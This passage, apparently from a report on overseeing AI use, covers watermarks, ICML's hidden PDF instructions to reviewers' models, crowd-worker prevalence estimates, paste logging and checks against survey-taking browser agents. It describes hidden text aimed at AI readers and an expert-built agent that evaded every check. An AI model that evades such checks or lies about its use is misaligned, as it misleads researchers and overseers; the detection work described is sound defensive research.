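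Suppose chance alone would put half the words in the favoured group, and the watermark raises this to 65%. A 200-word passage would then have 130 favoured words, and the odds of getting that many by chance are well below one in 10,000. A 20-word passage would have 13, and chance would produce at least that many about 13% of the time. If a person rewrites half of the longer passage, the expected count falls to 115, which chance would match or exceed about 2% of the time. That false-positive rate is too high to justify an accusation if the overseer is checking hundreds of documents.

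A watermark can provide strong evidence that AI wrote a long, unedited text, with a false-positive rate that can be calculated. But the company providing the model must have added the watermark and must let the overseer test for it. Somebody who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave it out, so a missing watermark is no evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Hidden instructions in the manuscript

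ICML 2026 put a hidden mark in the PDFs that reviewers received. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any LLM to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the file to a model and pasted the answer into the review form, the phrases would usually appear in the review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, call this a watermark too, but the method tests whether a model has read the file.

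False positives are rare because the organisers chose the phrases at random. If a reviewer who used no AI happens to write ten phrases from the dictionary, the chance that the organisers had picked two of those ten for that paper is about (10 / 170,000)², or roughly one in 300 million. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging at least one review, across all the reviewers under the ban on LLMs, at 0.0001. A person also inspected every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely found the hidden text and mentioned it. No classifier of writing style can offer such a guarantee, because some people naturally write like a model.

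The test's sensitivity is much less certain. In trials before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The detection rate could be lower, because a reviewer could edit the text, notice the instruction or use the model without copying its words. The method was also public for almost the entire review period. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the test may catch only the most egregious and careless uses.

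ICML's test flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. This is compatible with Pangram's 21%, because ICML counted only reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM, and the test caught them only if they made a particular mistake. Pangram looked for AI-written prose from anyone.

### Sanctions and the objections to them

ICML removed the flagged reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the 398 people designated to review in return for those submissions had broken the ban. Of the 506 reviewers, 51 (some possibly among the 398) had violations in more than half their reviews, and ICML deleted all their reviews and removed them from the pool. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says that the conference keeps the names of people who break its ethics rules and may give them to other conferences or journals that ask.

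ICLR gave detectors less weight, using them to choose which papers and reviews its area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, should examine. It acted only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Reviewers who posted such material risked having their own papers rejected. Requiring such evidence protects people from a detector's mistakes, but a fluent AI-written review without factual errors would pass. The check on consultants' reports has the same gap. ICLR says it rejected 779 submissions for procedural and content violations of every kind, so that total doesn't show how many cases involved AI.

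Authors object to AI reviews because they asked for an expert's opinion and may not want a model to read their unpublished work. Many reviewers reply that LLMs are part of how they now work. ICML tried to satisfy both groups. Its *Intro LLM Policy* let authors insist on reviewers who used no LLM, but only if those authors were willing to review under the same ban. No reviewer who strongly preferred the policy permitting LLM use had to follow the ban. Every sanctioned reviewer had explicitly agreed to the ban, which weakens the complaint that it was unreasonable.

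Reviewers may also object that the quality of a review matters more than how they wrote it, and that careless human reviewers go unpunished. Agarwal and colleagues answer that they were enforcing one specific promise, not judging quality or intentions. That is a fair defence of the rule, but the two phrases show only that a model contributed text to the review, not that it formed the opinion. *AI's latest casualty*, a forum post, argues that it is reasonable to suspect the 51 heaviest violators of outsourcing the intellectual work. This seems plausible for repeat violators, but some could have told the model what they thought of the paper first.

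ICML's rule was harshest on co-authors, who could have a paper rejected over a review somebody else wrote. The rule gives research teams a reason to choose their designated reviewer carefully. Whether that justifies the penalty depends on how much the co-authors could have known, and they rarely see how a colleague writes a review.

### Using these methods on the tram report

The city could likewise put a hidden instruction in the technical brief it sends to the consulting firm. It should state in the contract that it may run such tests, and have a person examine any match. The test would work only if the engineer gave the brief file to a model and kept the wording of the output. It will probably become less reliable, because attackers use hidden instructions to hijack agents, which gives AI companies good reason to train models to ignore them.

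A text detector could help the city decide which chapters to look at first. A high score on the braking chapter would be a reason to ask for drafts, but it would not show a breach if the contract allows AI drafting.

The city's best option for checking the safety margin is to ask the engineer to defend it in person. An official could change one assumption, for example by supposing there are wet leaves on the rails, and ask how the margin changes and why. An engineer who had only pasted in a model's answer would probably struggle, but one who had studied the answer until she could defend it might do well, in which case the meeting would not reveal where the margin first came from.

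## Estimating how many crowd workers use a language model

Suppose the city pays 1,000 crowd workers to each summarise a passenger's complaint, because it wants to know which details ordinary readers pick out. It can't interview them all the way it could question one engineer about her safety margin. Each summary is a single paragraph, with no citations to check and too little text for a detector to judge reliably. The city may never learn which workers used an LLM, but it can still estimate how many did. If it knows how often a detector errs in each direction, it can correct the detector's total for its expected mistakes.

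The city needs that estimate to decide whether the summaries are worth using, and researchers need it to plan experiments. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) simulated studies in which about 9% of participants had outsourced their answers. They found that the measured effects could shrink by 10% and the number of participants needed could rise by up to 30%.

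### Two studies from 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate about six months after ChatGPT's release. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for crowd work, a dollar to summarize a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for an LLM. They collected 48 summaries from 44 workers and kept 46 after dropping two duplicates.

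The researchers trained their own classifier because GPTZero, an off-the-shelf detector, detected only six of ten summaries they had made with ChatGPT. The human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries that crowd workers had written for an experiment published in 2019. For the AI examples, the researchers gave ChatGPT the workers' instructions and collected 320 summaries. The classifier was 99% accurate on summaries held back from training, and 97% accurate when tested with abstracts that were not in its training data.

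The classifier flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) when the researchers counted every summary with at least a 50% probability of being AI-written, and 15 (33%) when they required a probability of 98%. Their estimate of 33–46% therefore covers the difference between the two thresholds but omits the uncertainty from such a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals run from 31% to 61% for the looser threshold and from 20% to 45% for the stricter one.

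Keystroke logs provided a separate check on the classifier, which had not used them. Workers pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, but many had only copied phrases from the abstract. At the stricter threshold, the classifier labelled all five fully typed summaries as human. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, it labelled ten as AI. These results are reassuring, but five typed summaries are too few for a strong test. A classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of human work would still label all five as human about 17% of the time.

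Four to six weeks later, the researchers and three others repeated the task with 161 workers on Prolific, a platform for research participants. In Study 1 of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured how common LLM use was when workers received no instruction about it. The classifier flagged 33.3% of the summaries, and correcting for its errors gave an estimate of 35.4%, with an interval from 27.8% to 43.0%. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries with pasted text and 9% of those without. The article appeared in February 2025, when the data was more than a year and a half old.

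### Correcting for the classifier's errors

A classifier flags some of the people who used an LLM and some who didn't. The share it flags is therefore

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many people have had an infection when the blood test for it is imperfect. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

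If a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate flags 400 of the city's 1,000 summaries, the corrected rate is (0.40 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 41%. Roughly 412 workers used an LLM. The classifier flagged 371 of them, along with 29 of the 588 workers who didn't use one. The correction is small because the 29 false positives offset most of the 41 users it missed.

The answer is much less stable if the error rates are wrong. With the flagged rate still at 40%, the formula gives:

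| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 41% |
| 90% | 15% | 33% |
| 90% | 30% | 17% |
| 60% | 5% | 64% |
| 60% | 15% | 56% |

Sensitivity may fall when workers switch to a newer model whose prose differs from the classifier's training examples. If sensitivity drops to 60% and the city still assumes 90%, the city will report 41% when the true rate is 64%. A new task can also raise the false-positive rate, for example if it requires the formal, tidy sentences that the classifier associates with AI. The city would then overestimate LLM use.

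False-positive rates vary this much in practice. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked four OpenAI models to judge whether answers from seven surveys were AI-written. They counted every flag in four of the surveys as a mistake because those surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged 1% of the answers in one survey and 14% in another. GPT-4o's false-positive rate reached 59%.

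In their results for a July 2023 survey, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 49% of the answers. Given its average false-positive rate of 6%, the correction formula puts the true rate at 45% or more. GPT-4 flagged only 32% of the same answers, which is below its average false-positive rate of 42%, so the formula gives a negative number. A negative share is impossible, so the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

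The false-positive rate matters most when LLM use is rare. If a classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 6% of the work, the corrected estimate of LLM use is 1.2% with a false-positive rate of 5%, but 5.6% with a false-positive rate of 1%.

The interval around an estimate has to account for uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to estimate how often pairs of comments from different peer reviewers were similar. The researchers tested their classifier, GPT-5.4, on 164 pairs. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged three of the other 94. Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%. The researchers therefore ran the formula 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of papers and new plausible error rates, and reported the range containing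 the middle 95% of the results. This method still assumes that the error rates from the 164 pairs hold for all 65,704 pairs in the study.

The city should measure both error rates again on its own task. It can have several current models write summaries from the workers' instructions, edit some of them lightly, and see how many the classifier catches. To measure the false-positive rate, it needs summaries that it watched people write. Text from before ChatGPT is cheaper but may no longer represent how people write. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people's spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT appeared. If their writing has shifted in the same direction, a classifier will flag more honest work today than it would have in 2021.

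### Later estimates

Other researchers asked workers directly. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked participants whether they had used LLMs to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to Stanford's business school, the study had about 800 participants, all from Prolific, and the researchers promised them that admitting LLM use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. In June 2026, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Panels*, asked 1,201 Prolific workers in Germany about their use of AI on the platform.

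Researchers can also record what people do on the page. Rilla and colleagues logged copying and pasting on one page of a pilot study. Asher and colleagues flagged participants who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, then checked by hand whether each could have typed their answer.

The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, covering 712,930 submissions. They looked for messages sent to ChatGPT between the start and end of a submission, and used a model to classify whether ChatGPT's reply had answered or materially contributed to any part of the task.

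They also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026. About a fifth answered a direct question about whether they had ever used AI on a Prolific study. The rest took part in a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Some people see three harmless statements, and others see the same three plus "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study." Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true for them. If the average is 1.20 for the short list and 1.34 for the long one, about 14% of people have used AI.

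| Source | Date of data | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk summaries that a classifier flagged | 33–46% |
| *Prevalence and Prevention*, Study 1 | Mid-2023 | Prolific summaries, corrected for classifier error | 35% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Published 2025 | Workers who said they had used an LLM for open-ended answers | 34% |
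| Rilla and colleagues | Published 2025 | Participants who copied or pasted anything on one page | 45% |
| Asher and colleagues | May–July 2025 | Participants who appeared not to have typed their answers | 9% |
| Romberg and colleagues | June 2026 | Workers who said they used AI to write or choose answers | 6% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, direct question | July 2026 | Workers who said they had ever used AI on a study | 11% |
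| Sehgal and colleagues, list experiment | July 2026 | The same, asked indirectly | 14% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | December 2022–February 2026 | Weekly ChatGPT users with at least one assisted submission | 68% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | December 2022–February 2026 | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% |

### Why the figures differ

The 68% of workers and the 1% of submissions come from the same group. Its members had made about 1,750 submissions each, so someone who asked ChatGPT for help once in three years counts towards the 68% but hardly affects the 1%. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. An overseer who wants to know how much of a dataset was produced with AI help needs the rate per submission, because the rate per worker is more a measure of how many people are willing to try it.

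The task explains much of the gap between 1% and the figures from 2023. LLMs are almost ideally suited to summarising an abstract, whereas the chat histories cover more than 127,000 studies of many kinds. The platform matters too. In 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same survey on two platforms and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026).

Estimates from a single survey can vary several-fold depending on what counts as AI use. In the German study, 73% of workers reported no AI use, 6% used it to write or choose answers, and the rest used it for minor language edits. The rate is therefore 6%, or 27% if those edits count. The answer options also described what workers usually did, so someone who had used AI once could truthfully say no. Pasting is an even looser measure, because people paste for many reasons. When Rilla and colleagues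 blocked pasting in their main study and added checks against bots, only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

Workers probably underreport their LLM use. In a later experiment in *Prevalence and Prevention*, only 11 of 31 workers who had left strong signs of LLM use, such as stray text from the ChatGPT website, admitted it. Embarrassment may be one reason for underreporting, and forgetting another. In a follow-up to the July 2026 survey, 63% of respondents said they used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those people had used it on a study, as the chat histories suggest, the rate for the whole sample would be at least 43%, three times what the list experiment found. A list experiment makes it easier for reluctant people to report LLM use, but it doesn't help them remember one conversation among hundreds of studies. The workers who shared their histories may also have been unusual.

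Researchers disagree about whether to measure language model use before or after quality checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that a rate taken before routine checks overstates the rate in the data a typical researcher ends up with. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their point is fair in principle, but payment decisions, at least, filtered out almost no assisted work in the chat-history study. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and were made under instructions clearly prohibiting AI.

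These estimates mainly concern people who use a language model to help with their answers. Agents that complete a whole survey are a separate problem and seem to be rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a rate below 1% at 12 survey companies, but about 16% at a thirteenth.

### Which rate to use now

The figures of 33–46% and 35%, and the 34% published in 2025, are too old to use as current rates. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warned that their estimates would soon be out of date as tools and habits changed. The 2023 figures may also have been just as wrong for ordinary Prolific studies when they were new, because Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable rise in assistance over more than three years.

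For those studies, 1% is the best current starting point. The model that judged the chats can't have inflated this figure much, because workers messaged ChatGPT during only 1.8% of submissions. The figure could be too low, because 76.5% of the workers also used another chatbot more than once a month and the researchers did not see those conversations. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user. None of the 2026 data in the table comes from Mechanical Turk.

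If 41% of the city's workers used an LLM, about 93% of its classifier's flags would be correct, but if only 1% did, most would be wrong, as in the earlier example of 1,000 reports. The city shouldn't assume 1%, because its job is far more like the summarising task from 2023 than a typical survey. A pilot with a few hundred workers and newly measured error rates would give the city a better estimate than any in the table.

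## Detecting AI use in surveys and crowd tasks

To decide which of its 1,000 complaint summaries to leave out, the city needs evidence about each summary, not just an estimate of how many workers used an LLM. A short script on the web page where workers write the summaries can collect such evidence by logging key presses, pasted text and switches to other browser tabs. These logs work best for detecting a person who consults a chatbot. They can also expose a browser agent, which operates web pages as a human user would, if the agent enters text differently from a person.

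### Logging what people paste

Xu and Malkin tried this in July and August 2025 on 250 paid participants in the US. Their survey asked how people felt about drones collecting data on them, and it mixed multiple-choice with open-ended questions. They ran five versions:

| Version | Platform | Participants | Suspected of LLM use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| 5 minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
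| 10 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| 5 minutes, with copying and pasting blocked | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 27.5%, judged by hand |

Two rules about pasting accounted for most of the suspected AI use. One flags participants who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from somewhere else. The other flags anyone who pasted at least once for every open-ended question, which catches people who show the chatbot a screenshot instead of copying text. A single copy or paste isn't enough to flag someone, because 30.7% of participants copied or pasted when the survey allowed it. Sometimes the pasted text includes evidence of its source. One participant pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT", a label from ChatGPT's website, and deleted them before submitting.

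Xu and Malkin also counted participants as AI users if they admitted using AI when asked at the end, after a promise that the answer would not affect their pay. Nobody on Prolific admitted it, but 38.8% on Mechanical Turk did, and the pasting rules had already caught about nine in ten of them. Some admissions may be false, since people who click at random will sometimes click "yes", but a researcher would want to discard those responses too.

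The rules miss a participant who reads the chatbot's answer and retypes it. Xu and Malkin doubt that many people do this, because retyping saves no time, but it still spares the participant from thinking of an answer. Multiple-choice questions are a bigger gap because there is nothing to paste. In the chat histories that Sehgal and colleagues studied, 52.6% of assisted submissions included help with a choice, a rating or another answer from a fixed range. In 40% of assisted submissions, the worker consulted ChatGPT only once, so a rule that requires a paste for every open-ended question would often miss these submissions. The city is better placed than most researchers here because its task consists of a single open-ended answer.

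Most false alarms come from people who write in a word processor and paste the result. The city can reduce these false alarms by telling workers beforehand to type directly in the answer box.

Prolific offers a ready-made check that tracks more than 15 behaviours, including pasting and tab switching. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports that 98.7% of the check's flags were correct in the company's tests, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. If only 1% of respondents used an LLM, however, at most 63% of flags would be correct at that false-positive rate.

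Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm who had used an LLM. They developed their rules by reading the responses and logs, so the match between the rules and their suspicions isn't an independent test. They had tried to create known cases by assigning 88 student volunteers to use or avoid an LLM, but the students behaved differently from online workers. The Prolific figure is based on four people out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%.

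The gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance, but some of it may reflect organised fraud. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants came from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific.

### Trick questions and weaker signals

The survey included two odd questions meant to catch inattentive people, and suspected LLM users answered them differently from everyone else. When asked whom they would have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 participants did, and the rest of that group tended to pick a relative, a friend or a performer. A test that flagged anyone who chose a scientist would catch about a third of the suspected users and fewer than 1% of the other participants.

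The other question was "What's the shape of a red ball?" Among suspects, 80.4% answered "sphere" or "spherical", while 68.6% of the other participants answered "round" or "circle". Nearly a third of the others answered differently, so "sphere" would be a poor reason to exclude anyone. Length was more telling, as 41.3% of the suspects used more than one word, compared with 5.9% of the others.

These comparisons are partly between platforms, because 41 of the 46 suspects were on Mechanical Turk, where only eight participants were not suspected. A question that seems to separate LLM users from other people may instead separate Mechanical Turk workers from Prolific workers. Before relying on the dinner question, the city should test it on some people it can observe and on several current models.

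Two researchers also read the responses and suspected that an LLM had written 17.9% of them. The pasting rules and self-reports had flagged 80% of the participants who submitted those suspected responses. Xu and Malkin expect LLM text to become harder to spot by reading, because users can easily tell a model to write less polished and less detailed text.

Tab switching was a weaker signal than it first appeared. Flagging everyone who left the page at least as many times as there were open-ended questions matched the main rules' classification of 79.9% of participants, but flagging nobody would have matched 76.9%. Mouse clicks did little to separate the groups, averaging 71.8 for suspected LLM users and 69.1 for the rest. Suspects took longer to finish, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although that difference could be chance. Removing the fastest respondents, as researchers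 often do to improve data quality, would not have removed the suspected LLM users.

Test scores are also ambiguous evidence of AI use. Only 67.4% of the suspects passed a reading-comprehension question that current chatbots answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin think the suspects used an LLM for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. But in three Prolific studies, Asher and colleagues found that participants who appeared not to have typed their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a high score doesn't show that someone worked alone.

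Keystroke logs also have an advantage over text detectors because both sides can inspect them. If a worker disputes a finding, the city can point to a 600-character summary entered with 40 key presses. A detector's score gives the worker no specific evidence to respond to.

### Asking workers not to use LLMs, and blocking paste

Prevention would spare the city some of this work. In Study 2 of *Prevalence and Prevention*, the researchers randomly assigned 720 crowd workers to nine versions of the abstract-summarising task. Each version combined a type of request (none, an indirect one, or a direct one not to use LLMs) with a type of hurdle (none, the abstract shown as an image, or copying and pasting disabled).

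Estimated LLM use fell from 27.6% among crowd workers given no request or hurdle to 15.9% among those directly asked not to use LLMs and shown the text as an image. Asking workers only to do their best to summarise in their own words had no detectable effect. The image hurdle is now much less useful because ChatGPT gained the ability to read images while the researchers were writing the article.

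Prevention also had drawbacks. Workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords, a measure that correlates with human judgements of a summary's quality. The researchers suspect that these workers avoided copying phrases from the abstract because it might look like LLM use. Blocking paste removes the best evidence against people who use an LLM anyway.

Xu and Malkin tried both methods on their survey. On Prolific, they asked participants to agree to work without AI, and the number suspected of using it fell from four in 50 to none, a drop that could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, and 29.4% of participants then gave low-quality answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 13.7% sent no keystroke data, which suggests they had switched off the script and could still paste.

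The 27.5% in the table can't be compared with the 83.7% to measure how well blocking worked, because Xu and Malkin had to judge the responses behind the 27.5% without the pasting rules. They recommend leaving paste enabled and logging it. They didn't test blocking on Prolific, where they think it might do less damage. For the city, a direct request and a paste log are the better choice, since together they discourage some LLM use and keep evidence of the rest.

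### Agents that complete a whole survey

A person can also hand an entire survey to a browser agent. Rothschild and colleagues distinguish this from running an agent that keeps its own account on a survey platform with no human involved. The second approach is harder to sustain because some platforms check identity and devices and compare behaviour across many surveys.

Xu and Malkin tested the easier case in February 2026, with 270 runs of agents from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and Perplexity. Gemini's agent refused all 90 times. When told only to fill out the five-minute survey, Perplexity's agent finished it all ten times and Claude's finished it five times out of ten. When the survey asked respondents not to use AI, Claude's agent refused all 30 times and Perplexity's finished seven of 30. In 61 of the 63 surveys they completed, the agents answered that they had used AI. Asking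 respondents not to use AI and then asking whether they did takes almost no effort, and both steps worked on these agents.

The page logs would also have revealed the agents. Perplexity's agent pasted its text and got stuck when the survey blocked pasting. Claude's agent filled the boxes without producing any keyboard events. However, these were commercial agents on their default settings, and they are ten months old. Someone determined to cheat would tell the agent to lie or would build a different one.

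Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent in 2025 that could take online surveys. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the agent evaded detection 99.8% of the time. The result, published in the journal PNAS, showed that an agent could pass the checks researchers normally rely on. The study did not measure how many agents were taking surveys.

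For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. Their check detected AI agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most about 1% on every other platform.

Most of the detected responses looked like the work of older bots, which are simple scripts that fill in forms. Gordon told Retraction Watch that these responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. The researchers also gave the same survey to three AI chatbots, which outperformed humans on nearly every measure. Gordon and colleagues concluded that differences in the quality of human respondents across platforms were a bigger problem than agents.

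Careless human answers can resemble a bot's. CloudResearch, a company that recruits survey participants and sells fraud detection, paid suspicious respondents to take a survey during a live video call. Its staff saw rooms with 10 to 20 computers, where workers who didn't speak English filled in surveys together, according to CloudResearch's *The Bot Olympics*.

CloudResearch has since found some real agents. In *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson writes that they make up less than 0.1% of the company's traffic, and that most are crude but a handful are "genuinely impressive". The company has a commercial interest in a low figure, and it can count only the agents it detects.

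### What an environment check examines

Gordon and colleagues' main tool was an environment check, which looks for signs that software is operating the browser. One possible sign is a marker that browsers are supposed to set when a program controls them through the standard automation interface. The check doesn't depend on what the respondent writes, so it can also cover multiple-choice questions. Prolific, which developed the check, has not published the signals it uses.

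Prolific tested the check on four commercial agents and one that its own engineers had built to avoid detection. Each agent completed a survey 25 times. The human comparison group came from the Prolific participants with the highest approval ratings. Gordon reported how other checks performed on the same survey:

| Check | Agent runs caught | Humans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's environment check | 100% | 0% |
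| Score from reCAPTCHA, Google's bot filter | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Questions that few humans can answer | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 15% |

In the mouse data, humans averaged 85 movements per page, and most agents made six to ten. The right threshold for telling them apart depends on the survey's layout and length, so an overseer has to set it for each survey.

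The environment check caught all 125 agent runs and flagged none of the 124 humans in the final count. If its true false-positive rate were 2.4%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms among 124 people. False positives alone could therefore explain why the check flagged 1% or less of participants on most platforms. A 2.4% rate is too low to explain the 11–16% flagged on Mechanical Turk, but the false-positive rate might be higher there, because workers who use scripts to find tasks or fill in forms may look automated even when they answer the questions themselves.

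The 125 agent runs are weaker evidence than 125 independent tests would be. All 25 runs of each agent use much the same software, so a check that catches the first will probably catch the rest. A more cautious count is five agents caught out of five. A check that recognised only 55% of agent designs would still catch all five about 5% of the time. Prolific also did not pick the five at random, so they may not be representative. The test does not cover workers who consult ChatGPT in another window, because they operate an ordinary browser by hand.

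Westwood objected that Prolific funded the study and has a financial stake in its outcome, and that outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't given them access to the check. Two of the researchers work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. These objections are serious because Prolific sells access to participants and benefits if customers believe they are human.

There is a practical reason for the secrecy: publishing the signals would help people build agents that avoid them. Rothschild and colleagues, who include Gordon, similarly criticize Westwood for withholding the agent's code. Other researchers therefore cannot examine the software behind the best-known evidence on each side.

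Independent judges could test a secret check without publishing the signals it uses. CloudResearch's Bot Olympics, a contest with a $50,000 prize for an agent that gets past detection, is supposed to work this way. Researchers at MIT mix 500 humans with 500 agent runs, hide which is which from the companies whose tools they are testing, and publish both error rates. After webinars in May 2026, CloudResearch expected first-round results within weeks. *The Bot Olympics* (Paris, 2026), a set of slides from July, still listed that round as current and included no results.

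CloudResearch argues that an unclaimed prize would be strong evidence that undetectable survey agents don't exist yet. The evidence would be weaker than CloudResearch claims, because anyone making money from such an agent has a good reason not to enter.

### Testing the checks on people in the room

A check can also mislead if nobody has tested it on enough people known to be human. In early 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets, because the reaction times looked unnatural. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, compared the data with results from a similar offline task and found the suspicion unfounded. The original researchers accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but also made videos of bots completing three typical experiments.

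Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, had 211 people take their survey in person. They tried 12 checks on these people and on AI agents, and kept five that flagged fewer than 2% of the people and more than 40% of ordinary commercial agents:

- **Typing patterns:** unusually fast or even typing, too few key presses, or pasting of a kind that people rarely do.
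- **A reverse shibboleth:** a question in several parts that a model can answer easily and a person almost never can.
- **Hidden instructions:** two pieces of transparent text, one telling any AI to choose an unlikely option and the other to write an unlikely answer. ICML used the same idea on its reviewers.
- **reCAPTCHA:** a score for how human the respondent's behaviour on the page appears.

They treated anyone who failed at least one of the five as a possible agent:

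| Source of respondents | Failed the typing check | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 37.0% | 41.0% |

These figures are higher than Gordon and colleagues' for the same kind of platform, but the two sets of figures measure different things. A person at home who pastes a chatbot's answer or looks something up would fail a check without being an agent. People taking the survey in person had little opportunity to do either because research assistants were nearby. On Mechanical Turk, the typing check produced nearly all the failures, which fits the heavy pasting that Xu and Malkin saw there. So 11–16% of Mechanical Turk responses might come from automated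 browsers and 41% from any kind of AI help or automation, although the surveys also differed in date and sample. The difference between Prolific's 6.0% and the in-person 2.4% could be chance.

Fewer overseers will face the Mechanical Turk problem in future, as the platform stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

All the commercial agents that completed the survey on their own failed at least one check, even after the researchers told them how to avoid detection. Six agents that independent experts built without seeing the survey also failed at least one. A seventh expert, who knew all the checks and could practise on them, built an agent that was never caught. It did not try to get past reCAPTCHA, because that would have broken the terms of use. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned.

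Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent could not make money from surveys. That is reassuring for the city's complaint summaries, where pay is the only reason to cheat, but less so for a survey asking residents where to build the next tram line. A landowner along one route might pay $6 for each favourable response, and the cost may well fall. The city should write new checks for a survey like that and keep them private until it closes, because the seventh agent succeeded by knowing the checks.

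The researchers also asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the checks gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. Excluding those who failed lowered the Mechanical Turk average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Exclusions can therefore change a survey's result, but the higher ratings may not have come from agents. People who use AI for surveys probably do find it more acceptable, and excluding them removes a real opinion.

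### Patterns across a respondent's answers

Sometimes the overseer has only the finished answers, for instance when a supplier ran the survey and logged nothing. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested whether AI use can be detected from the answers alone. The researchers took three surveys from before 2020, when respondents had no chatbots to use, and generated AI responses to the same questions.

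One study measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI response a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. When a model wrote each answer from the question alone, the best text detectors reached 0.78–0.93. When an agent imitated a particular respondent through the whole survey, most detectors scored close to 0.5.

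The agents still behaved differently from people across the survey as a whole. They answered more of the optional questions (ten on average in one survey, compared with two for humans). Their answers varied less in length, were rarely as short as the shortest human answers, and stayed slightly closer to the question. Wang and colleagues' method compares a respondent with a few known humans on each of these four measures:

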